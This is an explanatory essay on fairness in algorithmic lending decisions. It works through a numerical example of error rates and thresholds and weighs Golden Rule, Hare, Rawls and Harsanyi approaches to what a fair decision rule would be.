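# Fairness in algorithmic decision making: what it means and how to achieve it in outputs

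## How an automated decision is made and where it can be unfair

Algorithmic decision making is the use of a computer procedure, usually a statistical model fitted to past cases, to decide something about a person or to advise the official who decides. Banks use such models for loans, employers use them for hiring, and judges use them when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) adds immigration detention, child maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility to the list. Algorithmic fairness is the study of when such decisions treat people fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term refers to fairness in the ordinary sense, which people already disagree about.

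People often explain fairness as treating others as one would wish to be treated in their place, within the norms of one's society. Judging a lender by that standard requires knowing what the lender did to the applicant. This is harder to see when the lender uses a model, because a refusal results from a series of choices, and people made most of them long before the application.

### From old loan files to a score

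When a woman applies for a loan, the lender already has records of what it knew about earlier borrowers when it lent to them and whether they repaid. But it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Mitchell and colleagues describe two imperfect ways around it. Developers can extend the model to kinds of applicant for whom they have no data, or they can assume that the old refusals were correct. An applicant who resembles the people this lender used to turn away could reasonably object that people like her never had the chance to show they would repay.

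The developers pick features from each file, meaning the facts that the model may use, such as income, debts and credit history. Mitchell and colleagues note that one person can score higher than another under one set of features and lower under a different set. Some of these choices are openly moral. In the United States, a bankruptcy disappears from a credit report after seven or ten years, depending on its type. This limit reflects a view about how long a past failure should count against someone and has little to do with prediction.

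The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged unfairness at nearly every step of the student loan company Earnest Operations' process. Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million in a July 2025 settlement. The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the lender's features in unusual detail. Until September 2017, one of its models used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college, so an applicant with a spotless record could lose points because other students at her college had defaulted. The office also alleges that this feature penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.

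Race and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. Deleting them from the data does not ensure fairness, because a model can compute much the same thing from the remaining features. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, explains that many ordinary features correlate slightly with sex, and enough of them together reveal it with high accuracy.

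The developers must also choose the target variable, which is what the model predicts. Even repayment has to be defined. In home-equity credit data from a 2018 machine learning competition, which *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026) analyses, the target is whether a borrower fell 90 days behind or worse. Under this definition, someone who lost a job, fell three months behind and later paid everything back is recorded as failing to repay, while someone who is always 80 days late is not. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, argues that "creditworthiness" is a construct that lenders needed for their own purposes and not a property that people simply have or lack. An applicant can object to the cutoff, or argue that the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what the lender ought to care about.

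A training procedure finds patterns linking the features to the target. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score, here the estimated probability that she will repay.

Suppose 600 people apply, 300 from group A and 300 from group B, which might be two races, or men and women. The model gives each person a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In A, 200 people score 0.8, and 160 of them would repay. The other 100 score 0.2, and 20 of them would repay. In B, 100 people score 0.8, and 80 of them would repay. The other 200 score 0.2, and 40 of them would repay. So in both groups, 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 would repay, as would 20 percent of those who score 0.2.

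These scores are about as good as two-valued scores get, but they are still open to complaint because each one describes a group of people. Of the 100 people in A who score 0.2, 20 would repay, and the lender's model can't distinguish them from the other 80.

### From the score to a loan

A score becomes a decision only when the lender sets a threshold, the score at which refusal changes to approval. Let a repaid loan earn the lender an amount G, and let a default cost it L. Lending to someone who will repay with probability p then brings in, on average,

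pG − (1 − p)L,

which is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(L + G). Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, call this probability the break-even point. They also note that in lending a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, which puts the break-even point above one half. If a default costs three times as much, it sits at 0.75. An applicant at 0.8 then earns the lender 0.2G on average, while an applicant at 0.2 loses it 2.2G. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2.

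L and G are the lender's loss and gain. The formula leaves out the harm a refusal does to the applicant. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that the usual ways of evaluating such models count every wrongful refusal as equally harmful, although being refused a loan for education is likely to matter far more than being refused one of the same size for a vacation home.

The threshold also affects whether a system passes a fairness test. These tests are usually based on decisions, so, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) observes, they assess a model together with a particular decision rule. If the lender in the example lowered its threshold to 0.1, all 600 applicants would get loans and the gap in approvals between A and B would disappear without any change in the applicants' scores.

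Real decisions involve more than comparing a score with a cut-off. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest used "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants before they could submit a full application. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected anyone without at least a green card, regardless of their ability to repay. Until 2018, staff could in practice override the model, and an underwriter could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The office says that some applicants in similar financial circumstances received different outcomes. When employees refused someone by hand, they chose the reason for the refusal notice from a drop-down menu, and if the true reason was not listed, they chose another. An applicant who accepted her score could still object to any of these practices. Staff rather than a model were responsible for much of this,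 so comparisons between automated and human decisions should not assume that the humans are fair.

Automation makes it easy to apply one rule to everyone. But *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a consistent, predictable rule can still put some groups at a disproportionate disadvantage, so people want more than consistency from a fair procedure. Fairness also depends on the range of possible decisions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a lender could offer longer-term loans at lower interest instead of only approving or refusing applications. Measures computed from approvals and refusals cannot show whether those two options were adequate.

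The decision then affects the applicant's finances and can affect later decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a loan that pays for professional training and leads to a raise, and of a loan that becomes burdensome debt. In either case, the borrower may return later with a different score, and her repayment history can enter the data used to train the next model. A refused applicant adds no repayment history. Other lenders may also refuse her if they use the same model or train their own on the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that an arbitrary error by one lender is not in itself a moral concern, but can become one when it shuts a person out of borrowing altogether. That seems too lenient towards the single lender, since the applicant may have needed the loan that month, but the argument does identify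 a harm that inspecting one lender's decisions would not uncover.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

In this example, we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which no lender knows in practice. Every decision therefore falls into one of four categories. "Positive" means either that the applicant repays or that the lender predicts repayment and grants the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
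|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Approved, would default (false positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives) | 20 | 40 |
| Refused, would default (true negatives) | 80 | 160 |
| Base rate | 180 of 300 = 60% | 120 of 300 = 40% |
| True positive rate | 160 of 180 = 89% | 80 of 120 = 67% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 180 = 11% | 40 of 120 = 33% |
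| False positive rate | 40 of 120 = 33% | 20 of 180 = 11% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs, in this case the share who would repay a loan. The true positive rate is the share of those people whom the lender approves, and the false negative rate is the share whom it refuses, so the two add up to 100 percent. The false positive rate is the share approved among people who would default. Most formal criteria for fairness between groups require one or more rates like these to be equal across the groups.

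The denominators are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by everyone predicted to have it, but that is the false discovery rate. The correct denominator, given in *Classification*, is the number of people who do not have the outcome. In the example, this mistake would change the conclusion. Dividing by the people approved gives 40 of 200 in A and 20 of 100 in B, so the lender appears to make this error at the same 20 percent rate in both groups. Dividing by the people who would default gives 33 percent in A and 11 percent in B.

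The word "positive" can be confusing, because in crime prediction it refers to the bad outcome. Mitchell and colleagues code repayment as 1 in their lending example and rearrest as 1 in their bail example. A false positive in a bail case is someone the court may keep in jail although she would not have been rearrested. A false positive in lending is someone who received a loan she could not repay. The loan can hurt her too, because a default can damage her credit. The lending applicant with the most obvious grievance is the false negative, who was refused a loan she would have repaid.

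Accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out right, hides these differences. The lender decides correctly for 240 of the 300 people in each group, or 80 percent, but most of its mistakes in A are loans to people who default, while most in B are refusals of people who would have repaid. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that a model can be highly accurate on average while systematically discriminating against a subgroup. The usual advice is to report accuracy separately for each group, which would catch many bad models but not this one, because its accuracy is the same in both groups. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out crude discrimination either. A lender that ignored the scores, approved everyone in A and refused everyone in B would be right 60 percent of the time in both groups.

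"Bias" has both a statistical and a societal sense. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. *Introduction* illustrates this with delivery estimates that are consistently a few hours too early, an error that doesn't necessarily wrong one group more than another. The lender's scores are not biased in this sense, because their averages of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B exactly match the base rates. Yet if B's lower repayment rate results from decades of worse schools and lower pay, a member of B may still think it unfair to be denied a loan because of the lender's correct estimate. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, where data accurately describe a world with objectionable social arrangements.

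### Complaints with and without a comparison

Each of the 40 people in B who would have repaid but were refused could make two complaints. The first is that she was a good borrower and should have had the loan, which she could say without knowing anything about the other 599 applicants. The second is that the lender refuses a third of the good borrowers in her group but only a ninth of those in A. The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction in 1974. On his account, justice gives people their due, but what a person is due sometimes depends only on facts about her and sometimes on how she stands in relation to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. John is owed the whole pie if someone has promised it to him, but if several people have a claim to it, nobody can work out his slice without counting the others.

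Some writers use "fairness" only for complaints about how a person is treated compared with others, and "justice" for the rest. American constitutional law makes roughly the same distinction. The equal protection clause covers comparative treatment, while the due process clause covers how a person should be treated regardless of how others are treated. People make both kinds of complaint about algorithms.

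The non-comparative complaint is hard to press because the lender can reply that only one in five people with her score would repay and that it had no way of knowing she was among them. This reply is decent if the lender's information was as good as it could reasonably have been, but much weaker if another bank statement would have distinguished her from those who would not repay. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) tries to make the complaint precise by defining a "desert decision", the decision a particular applicant would have received in the absence of unfairness. Its example is a bank that approves loans above a threshold score. To define the absence of unfairness, however, the paper assumes that the decision does not depend on the sensitive attribute once the applicant's other characteristics are fixed, so its account of what an individual deserves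 still relies on a comparison between groups.

Resolving one kind of complaint can make the other worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on justice describes a case where more candidates deserve an academic honour than there are honours to give. Honouring only some of them is unfair to the rest by comparison, but if nobody is honoured, every candidate gets less than she deserves. The lender could likewise refuse all 600 applicants. Nobody in B could then point to better treatment in A, but 300 people who would have repaid, 180 in A and 120 in B, would go without a loan.

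## Treating others as one would wish to be treated

A lender that refused all 600 applicants would treat them alike, but its staff would hardly want their own banks to refuse them in the same way. The Golden Rule makes this thought a general principle, that we should treat others as we would wish to be treated in their place. In *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, the philosopher Alan Tapper quotes versions from the Upanishads, the Buddhist Dhammapada, Plato's *Laws*, Seneca and the Gospels, and counts Hobbes, Locke, Mill and Darwin among the rule's later admirers. Tapper thinks the rule fails as a summary of morality.

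The positive form of the rule requires people to treat others as they would want to be treated. The negative form, or "silver rule", forbids doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Jesus used the positive form, while Confucius and the rabbi Hillel used the negative one. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, the philosopher Bill Puka considers the negative form easy to obey because every society broadly agrees on what counts as mistreatment. The positive form requires more, including fairness and even help. The philosopher Harry Gensler, who published a book-length defence of the rule in 2013, sees no real difference between the two, because anyone can reword a positive instruction as a negative one. Lending supports his view, because refusing a loan to an applicant who needs it to stay in college could be described as either not helping or harming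 them, and neither form of the rule settles which description is right.

The rule bears on fairness because it excludes double standards. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant over one late payment but would be outraged if his own bank held two against him. The philosopher Marcus Singer, whom Tapper quotes, argues that someone who applies a standard to others has no moral grounds for complaining when they apply it to him. On Singer's reading, the same standards apply to everyone's conduct, and nobody can, in general, claim a privileged position. The officer could comply by forgiving the applicant's late payment or by accepting the damage to his own credit, and Singer admits that the rule alone does not determine which.

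Tapper thinks this admission makes the Golden Rule redundant, because people who must know what justice requires before they can apply the rule can follow those requirements directly. He cites Archbishop Whately, who held that the rule presupposes a knowledge of justice and was never meant to supply it. This is a good argument against deriving all of morality from the rule, but a weaker one against using it, because people who know what justice requires still make exceptions for themselves. The loan officer may not notice that he is doing this until someone asks about his own late payments.

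### Objections to the plain wording

George Bernard Shaw advised against doing to others as you would have them do to you, because "their tastes may not be the same." Gensler illustrates the problem with a monkey who pulls a fish out of the water because he wouldn't want to be stuck in there himself. A loan officer who hates debt might make the same mistake by refusing every applicant, believing that this helps them.

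Tapper does not favor the rule but thinks this objection has limited scope. It would succeed completely only if people had no tastes or values in common, but almost every applicant wants the lender to read her file properly and tell her the truth. Where tastes differ, the officer can describe his own wish more generally. He doesn't want other people's opinions of debt to govern his borrowing, so he should not let his opinion govern the applicant's borrowing.

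Immanuel Kant raised a different difficulty in a footnote to his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A convicted criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge, who would not want to go to prison either. Loan applicants could argue the same way. All 600 want the money, so an officer who only imagined wanting it too would approve them all, and half would repay. A default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender would gain 300G and lose 900G, a net loss of 600G, instead of making the 60G profit its threshold brings in. The number of borrowers in default would rise from 60 to 300.

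The usual reply is that the judge must also put herself in the place of the people the criminal might attack next. Similarly, the loan officer has to consider the savers whose money he is lending as well as the applicant. Gensler adds that the rule does not require anyone to do whatever others want, a misreading he calls the Doormat Fallacy. An officer may refuse a loan if he is willing to be refused in similar circumstances.

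Tapper describes a debtor who, unlike Kant's criminal, wants too little. He owes someone $100 and considers how he would wish to be treated if he were the creditor. Being carefree about possessions, he wouldn't mind never seeing the money again, so he concludes that he need not pay. Tapper thinks he goes wrong because a person's obligations do not depend on that person's wishes. The case is awkward for defenders of the rule because nothing is wrong with the man's desires. They could answer that he wants to decide for himself whether to forgive a debt, and must therefore leave his creditor the same choice. This seems right, but it relies on a prior understanding of who may forgive a debt, which is more or less what Whately said.

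A fanatic who would accept the same treatment himself is harder to answer. R. M. Hare, the philosopher who did most to work through this problem, imagined a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to die if he turned out to be Jewish. Similarly, a loan officer might refuse women because he thinks only men should borrow, and sincerely believe that the bank should refuse him too if he were a woman. He applies the same standard to himself, so he does not break the rule as it is worded.

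### Repairing the rule

Gensler's version is "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." He divides applying it into four stages: know, imagine, test and act. The loan officer finds out how a refusal would affect the applicant. He imagines being refused himself, with her income, debts and plans. He asks whether he is now willing for a lender to refuse him if he were in exactly her situation. Then he acts, and he may refuse her only if the answer was yes.

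The word "now" matters a lot because the officer is asking how he presently wants to be treated if he were an applicant, rather than predicting how he would feel as one. A person thinking about addiction in advance can want her friends to help her stop, even though she would want them to steal pills for her once she was addicted. Similarly, the officer, thinking calmly, may prefer that a bank refuse him a loan he has only a one in five chance of repaying, even though he might want it on any terms if he were desperate for cash. He can then refuse an applicant who scores 0.2 without hypocrisy, and the judge can sentence the criminal for the same reason.

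The formula also handles Tapper's objection that the rule obliges a man to keep helping a neighbour who takes everything and gives nothing back. Tapper does not accept that Gensler has dealt with this. But the neighbour's history of taking without giving is part of the situation, and most people would agree that others could stop helping them if they had behaved like that. Similarly, a bank can turn away someone who lied on her last application.

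A drawback is that the officer's attitude is the one that counts, and an officer who has never been short of money may find it easy to consent to an imaginary refusal. Nobody can have exactly another person's experiences and remain the same person, or check by introspection whether he has imagined them correctly. But the rule doesn't require a perfect copy of the applicant's mind. Most loan decisions require only a few facts, such as what she needs the money for and what she will do without it, and the officer can ask her.

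Gensler's test works best when applied to how a lender decides. Many people would consent to a refusal at 0.2, but hardly anyone would consent to a false explanation for it, such as those Earnest's staff allegedly picked from their menu. Earnest's alleged use of the default rate at an applicant's college is harder to judge. Most people would resent losing points for what strangers did, though some might accept it if the rate improved the predictions.

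The fanatic still passes because he knows what refusal does to women, imagines it vividly and consents anyway. Gensler responds by examining the desire behind the consent. He discounts desires that are immoral, psychologically unhealthy or based on false information, and the fanatic's opinions about women and debt presumably include much false information. But a fanatic whose beliefs were accurate would still pass, and dismissing his desire as immoral assumes a standard that the rule did not provide.

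Hare's theory, universal prescriptivism, starts from the meaning of "ought". To say that an officer ought to refuse an applicant is to prescribe refusal in every case with the same features, whoever occupies each role. *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare's early statement of the argument, illustrates this with a man who has lent money to one person and borrowed from another, in a country where creditors can put their debtors in prison. He would like to jail his debtor. But if he says that he ought to, he must accept that his own creditor ought to jail him, which he can't bring himself to do. The argument works even if he owes nothing, since he can imagine being the debtor.

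In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare also argued that the officer can fully know what a refusal is like for the applicant only if he imagines himself in her place and comes to want, for that situation, what she wants, as strongly as she does. The officer then weighs these wants against those of everyone else affected, as if he were going to occupy each position in turn. This led Hare to a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

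This reasoning would change the lender's threshold, which so far depends only on its own gain G and loss L. Let a loan be worth W to a borrower who repays it, and let a default cost the borrower D. If she repays with probability p, lending does more good than harm on average when

p(G + W) > (1 − p)(L + D),

which is true when p is greater than (L + D)/(L + D + G + W). Suppose that L is 3G, as before, that W is also 3G, and that D is equal to G. The threshold then falls from 0.75 to 4/8, or 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 still gets no loan, but an applicant at 0.6, whom the lender would have turned away, now gets one.

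In this calculation, the women's combined preferences outweigh the fanatical officer's wish to stop them borrowing. That result depends on how many people hold each preference and how strongly. Hare conceded that a fanatic with a strong enough preference would win, though he doubted that anyone like that exists. The preferences of a large number of mildly prejudiced customers could also outweigh the women's, so the rule may not protect a minority.

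The calculation also leaves out groups. An officer who would accept being refused at 0.2 can honestly say so to applicants from both A and B, even though the lender refuses good borrowers in B three times as often as in A. Role reversal compares the applicant with the person deciding her case, but her complaint may be about how other applicants fared. To address that complaint, the officer has to treat the gap between the groups as part of her situation and ask whether he would accept being in B.

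The legal scholar Neil Duxbury, in *Golden Rule Reasoning, Moral Judgment, and Law* (2009), defends the rule as a principle of fairness for judging court decisions and legal reforms as well as personal conduct. He does this mainly by detaching it from anybody's desires, since otherwise it would entitle people to impose on others any preference they would happily have imposed on themselves. He considers Hare's account the most successful attempt at this, and a strong basis for never tolerating double standards in relevantly similar cases. But he thinks problems such as euthanasia and abortion expose its weaknesses, and he prefers a natural-law reading. Natural-law philosophers base morality on goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, that are worth having whether or not a particular person wants them. On their reading, doing to others as one would have done to oneself necessarily means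 doing them good.

This answers the fanatic more cleanly than Hare does, because a man's willingness to suffer a wrong does not make it good for him. The loan officer would have to consider the applicant's good rather than her wishes or his own. He could refuse her a loan likely to ruin her, even if she badly wanted it, but he could not refuse her a college loan out of contempt for women. This would not help him choose between a threshold of 0.5 and one of 0.75. He would also need to know what is good for people, which people disagree about. Duxbury closes by applying his preferred reading to the abortion debate, where much of the disagreement is over whose good counts.

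### What societal norms add

All of these repairs rely on something besides the officer's wishes, and so does the everyday explanation of fairness, with its proviso about the norms of one's society. Societal norms are shared expectations, customary or legal, about how people may treat one another in a given setting. They help to determine which wishes count. An applicant may wish for a gift from a bank, but she can expect an honest assessment. The judge can set aside the criminal's wish to go free because people expect courts to sentence those they convict, and the carefree debtor has to pay because people expect borrowers to repay loans. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Puka similarly argues that it is unclear how parents should apply the rule to children, or supervisors to employees, until a community's shared assumptions fill in the details.

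Puka also doubts that following the rule takes empathy. People can follow conventions of reciprocity instead, and he suggests that these may guide them better than trying to imagine another person's view, even in new situations where they have to extend the conventions. He thinks this is fortunate for the many people who are bad at seeing another person's side. Duxbury likewise observes that most people follow the rule unreflectively most of the time. A loan officer who reads every file with the same care and gives true reasons for his refusals could meet Puka's standard without feeling any empathy for the applicants.

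If that is right, automation seems less of a threat to the rule, since a computer can follow a convention. But the conventions described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article belong mostly to small groups. People who deal with each other face to face notice when someone fails to return good treatment, and they apply subtle pressure. Puka contrasts this with anonymous cooperation through institutions, where such failures can stay hidden, and he doubts that the rule can work on a broad scale. Applying to a national lender that handles thousands of applications is a clear case of anonymous cooperation, and an applicant may never find out that the lender treated her worse than she was entitled to expect.

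Conventions can also be unjust. Confucius put the rule at the centre of his ethics and linked it to human-heartedness, which is close to compassion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later Confucians stressed ritual correctness and increasingly read the rule through existing Chinese social conventions. It came to mean giving each social station its proper portion, and it acquired up to a thousand directives on etiquette and the duties of each role. In traditional cultures generally, people took the "others" in the rule to be people of their own class, gender or occupation. A nobleman could therefore treat peasants badly without breaking the rule as he understood it.

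American banks once treated applicants according to their social station. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, lenders commonly discounted a wife's income or required her husband's signature. A loan officer of that time who asked himself how a wife would wish to be treated might have concluded that she would want her husband to sign. He would have been applying the Golden Rule, but his society's norms would already have determined his answer.

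If such norms determine what each person may reasonably wish for, applying the rule can only confirm them. But Puka also allows for using the rule to judge whether certain conventions are legitimate. The officer would then test the convention by imagining the roles reversed and asking whether he would accept needing his wife's signature to borrow. Many men in 1970 would have said no, which counts against the convention because it means they were exempting themselves from a condition they imposed on women. John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, is a stricter version of the same test.

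The role-reversal test can miss bad norms. People who benefit from a norm and have never experienced the other position may sincerely claim that they would accept it. People who grew up on the losing side may have learned to want no more than the norm allows them. Critics then need to appeal to another norm, such as that a bank should judge borrowers by whether they are likely to repay. Role reversal is therefore good at exposing norms that their defenders would not live under, but of little use against a bad norm that everyone accepts. The proviso about societal norms makes most sense as a starting point. Existing expectations, which surveys can measure, give the rule its content, and anyone may challenge an expectation that its defenders would reject if they changed places.

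### Applying the rule without a person to imagine

A loan officer has been short of money or can at least imagine it, whereas a scoring model has no stake in any loan. When a formula makes the decision, nobody considers at that moment whether they would accept the same treatment. Derek Parfit thought the Golden Rule might be the most effective way, psychologically, of making people more impartial, because it requires them to imagine themselves in other people's positions. Tapper is sceptical, because a selfish man who reflects on how he would like to be treated still cares only about himself. Either way, a scoring formula has no motives that the exercise could improve.

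The people who build the system can still imagine themselves in the applicant's place before it is used. The managers who approve the features, the target variable and the threshold can each consider whether they would accept a refusal reached in that way. They have one advantage over a loan officer, because they must settle the rule before they know who will apply, and the computer then applies it without favouring friends. This is close to the kind of general prescription Hare had in mind. But they are choosing for thousands of strangers, and they will not meet the applicant whose circumstances the rule handles badly.

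A lender that automates its decisions also knows much less about what each person would wish. A loan officer can ask an applicant whether she would prefer a smaller loan or a longer term, but a scoring model has only her file. Because the file does not record how a refusal would affect her, the first step of Gensler's procedure cannot be completed. The lender could add a question to the application form, but it would have to decide how much weight to give the answers, and applicants would soon learn which answers helped.

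Ahmed Izzidien and David Stillwell tried to supply some of this missing knowledge from language. They defined a fair act as one that a person would accept if someone did it to them, and set out a way for software to sort sentences such as "the boy harmed the girl" into fair and unfair. The approach uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing words or sentences. A program derives them from large amounts of text, and expressions that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. To classify a sentence as fair or unfair, a closely related system measures where it falls on several scales, each built from a factor that social psychologists associate with fairness. This works only because embeddings already have a pro-social slant, which comes from how people write about helping and hurting.

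The related system reached an F1 score of 79.8 on a list of sentences when it used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that converts whole sentences into numbers. A second method, which added machine learning, reached 86.2. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of positive labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. These results suggest that ordinary language contains a lot of usable information about what people would not want done to them. Izzidien and Stillwell hoped that this information could also counteract prejudice in embeddings. They reasoned that even if a body of text contains praise for racism, people would typically not wish to be subjected to it. However, the software also has to learn what people wish from text, and a prejudiced text may be a poor record of what its targets want.

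Short sentences also leave out most of what matters. A boy who hurts a girl while pulling her out of the path of a car has not treated her unfairly, but a short sentence might mention only that he hurt her. A person who misjudged the case could hear the rest of the story, defend or withdraw her verdict, and be held responsible for it, whereas the program only returns a label. A high score shows that the program's labels match those on the list, but people dispute moral questions, so no list can give agreed answers to the hard ones.

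Credit refusals raise the same problem as Kant's example of the criminal who appeals to the golden rule against his judge. Hardly anyone would wish to be refused a loan, so a program that applied only this test to the sentence "the bank refused the woman a loan" would label every such refusal unfair, whether her chance of repaying was 0.2 or 0.8. To do better, it would need her score, the lender's threshold and reasons, and what she had wanted the money for.

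## Fairness among people with competing claims

Role reversal is much less useful when there isn't enough money for everyone, because nearly every applicant wants the loan. Suppose the lender in the example can afford only 150 loans this month, but 300 people pass its threshold of 0.75, 200 in group A and 100 in group B, all with a score of 0.8. A loan officer who imagines himself as any of them wants the money. Gensler's version of the Golden Rule helps a little, because the officer can consent to being refused for lack of funds. But he could probably consent to this whether the lender chose by date of application, by need or in alphabetical order, so his consent does not settle which of these is fair.

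He needs a way to compare the applicants with each other. He could require similar treatment for similar people. He could ask which rule he would choose if he didn't know which applicant he was. Or he could ask how strong a claim each applicant has, where a claim is a reason he owes that person the loan, rather than a reason the loan would be useful.

### Treating like cases alike

Aristotle thought that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, illustrate the idea with a cake for two people. Half each seems fair if we know nothing else about them, but not if one is starving and the other is full, or if the cake is a reward for work and one did twice as much. Aristotle thought that differences between people are sometimes irrelevant. For example, the penalty for a killing should be the same whether a rich person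 killed a poor one or a poor person killed a rich one. In other matters, such as what a government distributes, each person's share should be proportional to some relevant quality, which Aristotle called worthiness.

A loan only partly fits this scheme. Aristotle counted private contracts among the dealings in which it doesn't matter who the parties are, but a lender that ignored who its borrowers were would soon go bankrupt. Someone therefore has to decide which facts about them count. The 300 applicants with a score of 0.8 differ in almost every other way. One may need the money to stay in college while another wants a newer car. Bothmann and colleagues point out that no two people are equal in every respect, so calling them equal for some purpose is always a normative choice. Computer scientists who put the maxim into mathematical form face the same choice when they define how similar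 two people are.

In 1982, the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the maxim is empty because some outside value must first determine which people and which treatments are alike, and anyone who has that value no longer needs the maxim. If the lender's rule is to approve everyone above 0.75, an officer who refuses someone at 0.8 has broken the rule, and saying that he also treated her differently from someone else adds nothing. Westen wanted lawyers to abandon the rhetoric of equality. Archbishop Whately had similarly objected that people need to know what justice requires before they can apply the Golden Rule.

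Other legal scholars replied that Westen had shown only that the maxim is insufficient on its own. Anyone who accepts it still has to give a reason for treating two people differently. It can also change what someone should do. Suppose a judge gives probation to one of two equally guilty twins, then decides before sentencing the second that probation was too lenient. She now thinks the second twin should go to prison, and the only reason to give him probation is that his brother got it. That is a real reason, though not always a strong one. A lender that mistakenly approved one applicant with a score of 0.2 would hardly owe loans to the other 299 people with that score.

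The maxim rules out some ways of handing out the 150 loans, such as serving everyone in group A first. But if the 300 applicants are alike in every relevant respect, the lender can give them all the same outcome only by refusing them all.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's place

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know general facts about psychology, economics and society, and they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice. They don't know which position in society will be theirs. A loan officer behind a similar veil would choose a lending policy without knowing whether he would be in A or B. He would have to find a single rule he would accept in every applicant's position, whereas in ordinary role reversal he considers one applicant's position at a time.

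Suppose groups A and B are the same size. One policy would give each member of A a welfare of 80 and each member of B 30, while another would give them 60 and 40. The economist John Harsanyi, who used this kind of thought experiment in the 1950s, held that someone who knows nothing about which position they will occupy should treat every position as equally likely and maximise expected utility. This favours the first policy, which has an average welfare of 55 rather than 50. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes Rawls's principle that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". That favours the second policy, because the worse-off group gets 40 rather than 30.

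Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for estimating their chances and would be choosing terms for their whole lives, so they would protect themselves against the worst position. This argument is weaker for the two lending policies, where the chance of being in B is plainly one half. His principle also would not prefer a third policy giving A 80 and B 40 to one giving them 60 and 40, which is odd because A would gain 20 and nobody would lose. As *Original position arguments* recounts, the economist Amartya Sen criticised the principle on these grounds, and some philosophers have proposed amending it to maximise the welfare of the worst off first and then, if there is a tie, that of the next worst off. The amended principle selects the third policy.

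Rawls applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, courts, property law and economic system, and did not intend it as a formula for individual loans. He also gave equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over it. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. A lender that chose its threshold to help its worst-off applicants would be borrowing an idea from Rawls, but could not claim that his theory required it.

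Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, turned the thought experiment into a measure that developers can use when they train a model. They imagine a person who knows that she will be one of the people the model judges, but not which one. If the model's decision gives her a benefit b, her utility is

u(b) = b^α,

and the model's fairness is the average of this utility over everyone. When α is 1, only the average benefit matters. A smaller α makes her more averse to risk, so that low benefits count for more, and as α falls towards minus infinity only the worst-off person matters, as in Rawls's principle.

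The 80 and 30 policy still scores higher under considerable risk aversion. If those numbers are benefits and α is one half, the two square roots add up to 14.4 for 80 and 30, against 14.1 for 60 and 40. The policies tie only when α reaches zero, where the formula becomes a logarithm, because 80 × 30 and 60 × 40 are both 2,400. Heidari and colleagues concentrate on values between 0 and 1, and their measure favours 80 and 30 throughout that range, so ordinary risk aversion does not change the choice here from Harsanyi's to Rawls's.

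Heidari and colleagues mainly wanted to show that equality can be a poor guide. In their example, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality favours the first model, although four of the five people do better under the second and the other loses only 0.02. Their own measure favours the second. Giving strict priority to the worst off would mean choosing the first model to spare one person that tiny loss, which seems a reason not to make the priority so strict.

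They tested the measure on the records behind COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping average utility above a set floor. As they raised the floor, accuracy fell, but so did inequality between individuals and the gaps in error rates between racial groups. Inequality and the gaps fell partly because a high enough floor makes the model give nearly everyone the favourable prediction, which leaves hardly anyone to treat differently, and the gaps disappear.

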